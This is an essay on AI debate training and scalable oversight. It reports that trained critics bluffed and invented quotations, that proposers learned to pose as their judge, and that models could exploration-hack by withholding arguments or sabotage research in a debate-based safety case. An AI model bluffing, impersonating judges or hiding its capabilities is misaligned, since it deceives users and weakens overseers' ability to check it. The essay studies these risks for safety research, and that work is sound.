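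Rules could block some of the critic's tricks. Both sides could give their closing statements at the same time, or the critic could lose reward when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. Each rule removes one trick, and nobody knows yet whether a short list of rules is enough or whether the critic will always find another.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

Model judges tend to favour the side that writes more. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, the critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem. A proposer that loses whether or not its solution is right learns nothing from the reward. The researchers therefore set a limit and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Khan and colleagues had capped their debates at 900 words in total for a similar reason.

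A word limit addresses the bias towards length but not the other biases. With a 150-word limit, the DeepMind critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up. So in its present form, debate training rewards the critic for winning rather than for honesty, and prevents only some of the dishonest ways to win.

### Whether discarding the critic discards the skill

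Developers might not mind a dishonest critic, since they keep only the proposer's answers. If the critic were a separate model, they could delete it, along with nearly everything it had learned.

In the DeepMind runs, one model played both proposer and critic, so releasing the proposer also releases the critic, without its prompt. If a user asked the model for the strongest possible case against a neighbour's planning application, the task would be close to what the critic practised. The model might give a fair list of objections, or it might invent a quotation from the application.

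Whether the critic's bluffing would spread to other tasks is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning may have tied it to the critic's prompt and to mathematics, in which case it would seldom appear elsewhere. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misbehaviour learned from a faulty reward can spread, so developers shouldn't assume that the bluffing will stay confined to the critic role. Giving the critic its own weights would largely avoid the problem but use more memory.

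In debate, proposers facing a critic also did not learn to persuade by posing as the judge. A developer who chose debate over training on the judge's verdict alone would get a model that manipulates less when answering questions and has more practice attacking others' answers.

### Persuading people without debate

None of these experiments measured whether debate training makes a model better at persuading people. The experiments by Arnesen and colleagues and by the DeepMind researchers, as well as the smaller 2026 run, all used models as judges. People judged the debates in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues (2026), but those debaters had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues list persuasion among the behaviours they want to connect to debate in later work.

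Researchers could test this without much difficulty by comparing three versions of a model: one before debate training, one after it, and one trained for as long on the judge's verdict alone. Each version would discuss a set of true and false claims with people, with no opponent present, and researchers would measure how far people's opinions moved. The false claims matter most, because a model that became more persuasive only about true claims would be better at teaching and would not pose much of a threat.

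The tactics learned in training suggest that debate training makes models only slightly more persuasive. Capital letters and invented quotations worked on a small model with its reasoning switched off, but a person who can scroll up and read the solution would catch a false quotation. The transfer between judges that Arnesen and colleagues found suggests a larger effect, as does the likely move to better judges, since a critic has to learn better arguments to persuade them.

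Other researchers have measured and improved AI's ability to persuade people without using debate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more so. One training method used a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, similar to the selection Khan and colleagues used on debaters. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

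The consultancy experiments would lead one to expect that loss of accuracy, because a person talking to a chatbot hears one side. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debating champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Published debate training has so far dealt with short stories and maths problems, so it is very unlikely to have contributed to either result.

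Debate research adds very little for anyone who wants a persuasive model. A campaign or an advertiser can measure whether people change their minds and train on that directly, which is a better signal than the verdicts of a small model checking algebra. Picking the best of several drafts is a standard technique, so neither the resemblance between the two selection methods nor their dates is evidence that one influenced the other.

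Debate is more likely to add persuasive ability by accident than by design. Suppose a company uses debate to train its general-purpose model on fuzzy tasks such as research plans and policy summaries, with a judge good enough that only strong arguments move it, and with one set of weights to save memory. This would train the model to persuade on the kind of subject that people argue about. Because users would then meet the model with no opponent to answer it, the 2024 consultancy results are a better guide to this case than the debate results. In Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments, more persuasive models led to worse judgments.

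## Whether the gains help safety more than capability

Most people on both sides of this dispute accept that better supervision makes models more useful. They disagree about whether AI should do the tasks that better supervision makes possible, and about what would happen if safety researchers left others to develop the methods.

### Keeping AI to simpler tasks

On 25 January 2023 David Krueger, who ran an AI safety research group at the University of Cambridge, posted a short critique of this family of methods, which he calls super-human feedback. *My use of the phrase "Super-Human Feedback"* applies the label to debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling (in which people train models to help them evaluate other models). All three aim to give an AI system better feedback about a person's intentions than that person could give unaided. Most researchers call this field scalable oversight.

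Researchers often motivate scalable oversight with the example of an AI chief executive, whose supervisors could not check all of its decisions without help. Krueger argues that people should not build one. He wants developers to make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge on their own or with conventional tools, and he wants broad agreement against building anything more ambitious. On that view, a method for supervising work beyond human judgment mostly adds abilities that the world would be better off without. He wrote that, from this position, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research.

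Krueger advised extreme caution with the defence that somebody else will do the work anyway. The defence may hold for years and then fail when one researcher's choice helps to set a norm for everybody. He also saw one use for AI assistance that fits his own programme. A pharmacy, for instance, could issue a prescription only if the pharmacist approves it alone and then approves it again with an AI pointing out possible drug interactions. This kind of help can only block an answer, so it doesn't let a system attempt anything new.

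In a later edit, he wrote that the circularity of the safety argument worried him more than capability did. Developers argue that a new system is safe because the assistant that helped train it was safe, but nobody has yet built the first safe assistant.

One reply argued that a model capable of running a company is dangerous whether or not anybody gives it that job, because a deceptive model could use the same competence against people. It said that any norm should be against training such large models. It also argued that training ever smarter models, then fine-tuning them only on tasks whose results can be observed in the world, would produce systems skilled at manipulating whatever developers measure.

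Another commenter doubted that Krueger's simpler path avoids the problem. Krueger expects this path to need systems that learn from fewer examples, because there is not enough human labour to supervise them otherwise. Learning from fewer examples is a very general capability, so his alternative has an externality too.

A third commenter agreed with Krueger, but for reasons of incentives. The commenter argued that no profit-seeking company could ignore superhuman supervision once models were good enough for it to work, so safety researchers had no reason to start early on an area with such high externalities. They would do better to study supervision of particular things, such as judgments about human wellbeing. The prediction about companies has held up fairly well. By late 2025, DeepSeek was training verifiers for its own mathematical models, and other companies were reportedly scaling up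 rubrics. But if companies would have developed these methods without help, the safety researchers who went first did less harm than the commenter feared, and also less good.

### What companies keep to themselves

*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) lists reasons AI companies might withhold safety work, including that rivals could use it to improve their models without using it for safety. A commenter thought this applied particularly to scalable oversight, which seemed to be a large share of the safety research done at AI companies and useful enough for capabilities that they probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. The post's author agreed that such work is hard to handle and had no good solution, except perhaps having a trusted intermediary decide which details are safe to share.

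Secrecy limits the externality to one company, but it also hinders safety work. If three companies each develop debate training in private, each has to discover separately that critics need a word limit, and outsiders cannot look for flaws in any of the three versions. A rival with no interest in safety loses little from the secrecy, because it can hire people who know the method.

Accounts of what companies publish conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on catastrophic risk is published. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind still published its debate experiment in August 2026, including the word limits and lower learning rate that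 made it work. This is some evidence that the company did not see debate training as a major commercial advantage, though a safety paper may also pass review for other reasons or after a delay.

Publication also favours the profitable parts of a method. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* includes the argument that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. With debate, a reckless company could adopt the critic, which raises accuracy, and leave out the expensive tests for deception. It would still get some safety benefit, because a model trained against a critic doesn't learn to pose as its own judge. Debate is unusual in that a company cannot easily copy its gain in accuracy without also copying the correction that produces it.

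### Whether debate is the neglected part

Another criticism is that debate might help but doesn't deserve much effort. In a discussion of research directions for newcomers, one critic argued that debate could be part of a solution to alignment, but not the hard or neglected part. Giving debaters access to each other's internal workings might enable them to expose deception, but it doesn't ensure that they will try. If developers could reliably get a model to do its best to expose deception, they would already have a model that reliably does what they want.

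The same critic also suspected that debate would become dangerous at a lower level of capability than methods that condition a text-predicting model to produce useful work. The danger is that a model may become deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. Amplification by imitation seemed safer to the critic, but only to the extent that it was less efficient.

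That ranking was a guess, and the training runs described so far cannot show whether it was right, because maths problems and short stories give a model little opportunity for prolonged deception. The runs do show that rewarding a critic for winning teaches it to bluff, though proposers trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge.

A participant in the same discussion answered that debate doesn't have to work forever, only long enough to align a system that can then solve the problem for its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The critic accepted the aim but replied that nobody knows at what point the rocket will explode. The critic expected many people to propose debate schemes, but hardly anyone to have a principled argument for how far it is safe to push them.

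Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, defended such research in a separate exchange. He argued that even if companies race with no coordination, researchers can develop techniques that those companies use, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. His opponent thought that some fatal failures would remain after a realistic amount of work in the time available, and that a technique hiding the symptoms of deeper problems would then probably do net harm.

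With 25 years to get things right, the opponent would have been keen on most practical approaches, including debate. They estimated that, without a huge slowdown, there was perhaps a 25% chance that a low-risk winning strategy exists and under a 10% chance that people would find and follow it. Shah replied that the two had found their real disagreement and that he would probably not pursue it, because arguments with people who regard all current alignment work as net negative seldom get anywhere useful. He had also put the chance that developers will soon build transformative AI to strict formal specifications at far below 1%, though his opponent hoped such specifications could at least inform regulation.

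Experiments on debate are unlikely to change either of their minds, since the opponent's verdict depends on how much time is left and would apply to almost any technique. But learning how and when debate fails catastrophically seemed valuable to the opponent, while showing that a version of it scores higher on a benchmark probably did not. By that standard, the DeepMind experiment's most useful findings are that the critic made up quotations and that accuracy collapsed without a word limit, and the opponent would give up the gain in accuracy.

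### Work that the market will not pay for

TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested asking two questions about a laboratory's research instead of arguing about whether it is real alignment research. The first is whether the research has a chance of reducing catastrophic risk, counting any speedup of AI against it. The second is whether the market, governments and social status already reward it enough.

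Debate on maths and programming does badly on the question about rewards, since companies profit directly from better answers there. Debate on much ordinary office work does badly too. If a model drafts contracts that lawyers dislike, the company selling it will hear about it within weeks. The case that debate helps safety more than capability is stronger for work whose errors never reach a customer. If a company asks its best model whether the next model is likely to deceive people, a subtle mistake in the reasoning of its 60-page analysis won't lose the company a sale or make a test fail.

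People who want more research on scalable oversight usually have this kind of work in mind. In a 2026 discussion, one researcher argued that the AI safety community puts too much effort into studying scheming (AI systems secretly working against their developers) compared with scalable oversight. Another agreed that the community had underinvested in "differentially making AIs better on extremely hard-to-check, conceptually loaded work". This second researcher thought it had also underinvested in AI control (measures meant to keep an AI safe to use even if it is scheming) and in experiments on models deliberately built to misbehave, but had no strong view on whether scheming as a whole got too much effort. They attributed perhaps a third of the risk to schemers that appear before AI has made human researchers obsolete, and the other two thirds to the period after that, when people would ideally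 have handed safety research over to AI. They still favoured about 1.5 times more effort on the early schemers, because improving the handover without improving AI in general is much harder.

The researcher who wanted more scalable oversight conceded that helping AI systems do good alignment research blends into ordinary capabilities work, which also makes it socially awkward for safety researchers. Both researchers therefore agree that hard-to-check work matters a great deal for safety, but that its differential benefit is lower than that of work on scheming. They disagree about how much to discount it for that reason.

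Some oversight research more clearly helps safety more than capability. In a note on the field, a researcher who supports this work singled out experiments in which testers look for ways an AI could subvert its supervision if it tried. A company that only wants better answers has less reason to run these experiments. The same researcher doubted that debate or amplification would work for arbitrarily powerful systems and advised aiming at AI that is roughly human-level or somewhat beyond.

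### A safety case built on debate

Advocates also value debate because it might support a positive argument that a system is safe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced plans to dramatically expand research on debate, and it used *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to identify missing research. The institute doesn't sell models, so its funding for debate doesn't depend on whether debate is profitable.

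The system in the sketch does AI research inside a company, and the worry is that it will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. One copy answers questions from staff and cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues expect 12 hours of this work to replace one or two weeks of human labour. The argument starts from the two claims described earlier, that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies and that debaters who play that well rarely give wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues add that continued training while the system is in use keeps the share of wrong answers below a limit, ε, and that a system with an error rate that low cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

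Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes 500 important decisions in a run and that ε is 1%. It can then make about five bad decisions per run. If sabotage would take 20 coordinated bad decisions, one run is not enough, and the reset stops the agent from building on what it did in earlier runs. But ε is an average across runs, so a deceptive agent could behave perfectly for nine runs and make 50 bad decisions in the tenth. The developers therefore also have to check its work and retrain it often.

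Buhl and colleagues take the underlying mathematics from Christiano. Let ρ be the greatest harm that one decision can do, k the number of steps before the next retraining, and T the total number of steps. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one grows no faster than

ρ · k · √T.

If the system runs for 100 times as many steps, the bound on total harm rises only tenfold, so the bound on average harm per decision falls. But the guarantee is worthless if ρ is huge, as it would be if a single decision could start a war. The sketch therefore covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable.

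A model could also defeat the argument by exploration hacking, avoiding certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might know the objection that would expose its own side and never raise it. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not holding back.

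They state that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They had in mind the prover–estimator game, a debate protocol that Guan and Hou failed to get small models to learn. The protocol also gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would change the result, so it might be safe but leave much of the work undone.

Research on the missing pieces would help safety much more than capability. For example, a guarantee against exploration hacking would not make a model better at maths, and companies don't need one to sell chatbots. The setting is less reassuring, because the sample tasks include ordinary capabilities engineering, such as choosing how a computer-using agent's scaffold should store its context. A safety case that convinced a company to run such agents around the clock could speed up AI progress far more than two extra points of accuracy would.

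### The precedent of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest worked example of this dispute, and the clearest case of a widely used technique that came out of the research programme behind debate and amplification. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that he worked on RLHF at OpenAI because the more ambitious schemes all involve learning from expensive feedback, which most researchers then thought impractical. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and go on to debate.

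RLHF was therefore influential, and the disagreement is about what would have happened without safety researchers' work on it. Christiano thought its commercial importance was small at first because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would certainly have developed it by the time it mattered more. He also expects safety research in general to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

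He also argued that delay is less useful than it seems. If companies hold back a technique, people underestimate what AI can do and then discover it all at once. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous.

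Oliver Habryka thought this badly underestimated ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. He attributed most of its success to RLHF and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano credited the free chat interface and the public's surprise at how far models had come. They then tried to estimate the effect in weeks in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

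Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought a lasting increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka believed the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general intelligence. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

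All of these figures are guesses based on thin evidence. OpenAI had released two versions of the same model family, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, but commenters pointed out that their training data may also have differed. A later comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as proof that nothing could replace RLHF, but this argument relied on an outside observer's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

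Another commenter objected to Christiano's defence, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner and somewhat differently, and that the harm of speeding things up has to be weighed against the benefit.

### How many days a technique costs

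A simple model makes that comparison easier. Suppose safety researchers publish a technique d months before anyone else would have found it, and that AI progress runs faster by a fraction f while only the technique's early arrival makes the difference. After d months everyone would have had it, so from then on progress runs at the same speed either way. Later capabilities arrive earlier by

f × d months.

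The next table uses invented values. Its last column also relies on the unsupported assumption that losing a month of preparation raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points.

| Technique arrives early by (d) | Speed-up of progress (f) | Later capabilities arrive earlier by | Added chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | less than a day | 0.004 points |
| 12 months | 2% | about a week | 0.05 points |
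| 12 months | 10% | about 5 weeks | 0.24 points |
| 36 months | 2% | about 3 weeks | 0.14 points |
| 36 months | 10% | about 16 weeks | 0.72 points |

Christiano's estimate of his own effect fits this model. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and wrote that he had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. This is consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

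Later events can shrink the figure. Christiano guessed, in the argument about agents, that a slowdown would offset about half of a speed-up once companies run out of easy improvements. If so, every value in the table halves. If progress later doubles in speed for unrelated reasons, a lead of one week today becomes half a week. If progress instead speeds up because it feeds on itself, the lead stays at a week, because every later event also happens a week earlier.

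Suppose debate training lowers the chance of catastrophe when dangerous systems arrive from 10% to 9.5%. That half-point reduction is larger than the harm in every row but the last, but it assumes that no one would otherwise have discovered debate. If others would have found it a year later and dangerous systems are five years away, companies will be using it by then in either case, and the early start gives only an extra year to learn where debate fails. If that year reduces the risk by 0.1 points, publishing early is worthwhile when the speed-up is 2% and harmful when it is 10%.

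The assumption that someone else would soon have found the technique therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit, so it does not by itself make the research worthwhile. If debate does not make a system safer at a given level of capability, for example because it produces models that are more accurate but equally deceptive, there is no benefit to offset the harm. Even the smallest speed-up then makes the research harmful, and a larger d makes it more harmful.

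The hardest number to estimate is f. Samanta and colleagues got their gains on small models, and the two extra points in DeepMind's runs would not noticeably change the pace of the field. But f could be many times higher if debate made training on research and planning tasks work, or led companies to trust agents with in-house AI research.

### Measuring the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked in 2022 for measurements of safety and general capability side by side. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which they both helped write, applied the idea to benchmarks. The researchers ran many language models on a range of ordinary capability tests and combined the results into one score per model, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

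They used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two lists. If n models have ranks that differ by D₁, D₂ and so on, the correlation is

1 − 6(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. Two ranks differ by one place, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could move up the safety ranking just by training a more capable model.

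Scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, including two benchmarks that researchers use to study scalable oversight. One has questions about long stories, the same kind used in Khan and colleagues' debates, and the other has graduate-level science questions. Some measures did not follow capability, and more capable models looked more dangerous when tested on knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary progress as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

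The finding matters less for debate than it first appears to, because the correlation concerns how well models answer the questions by themselves. Debate researchers use the same questions to test whether a judge who cannot read the story does better with two debaters than with one consultant. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with two debaters, using the same underlying models in both setups, and a correlation across models does not measure that difference. The correlation does count against using a higher score on the story questions as evidence that a new model is easier to supervise.

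A fairer test holds the models fixed and changes the protocol. In 2025 Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery proposed measuring how much more a protocol rewards a model for arguing truthfully than deceptively. A more capable model doesn't automatically raise that difference, since it may get better at both. Engels, Baek and colleagues, also in 2025, studied how well supervision works as the capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised model grows. They gave models Elo ratings, like those used in chess, for four oversight games, then estimated how often a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger model, would succeed. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games.

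Krueger had asked for a first safe assistant to build the rest on. This study assumes its chain starts with one, and even then debate fails about half the time. Debate still did far better than the alternatives, which is the sort of advantage its advocates need to show. But the games were artificial, and nobody had trained the models through such a chain.

The most direct test would take two equally accurate models, one trained with a critic and one without, and count how often each deceives or cheats. In DeepMind's runs, proposers trained with a critic were more accurate than those trained without one and did not learn to pose as the judge, so debate made the model safer on that one behaviour at a given level of ability. The researchers did not test whether the critic's bluffing carries over to the model's other work.
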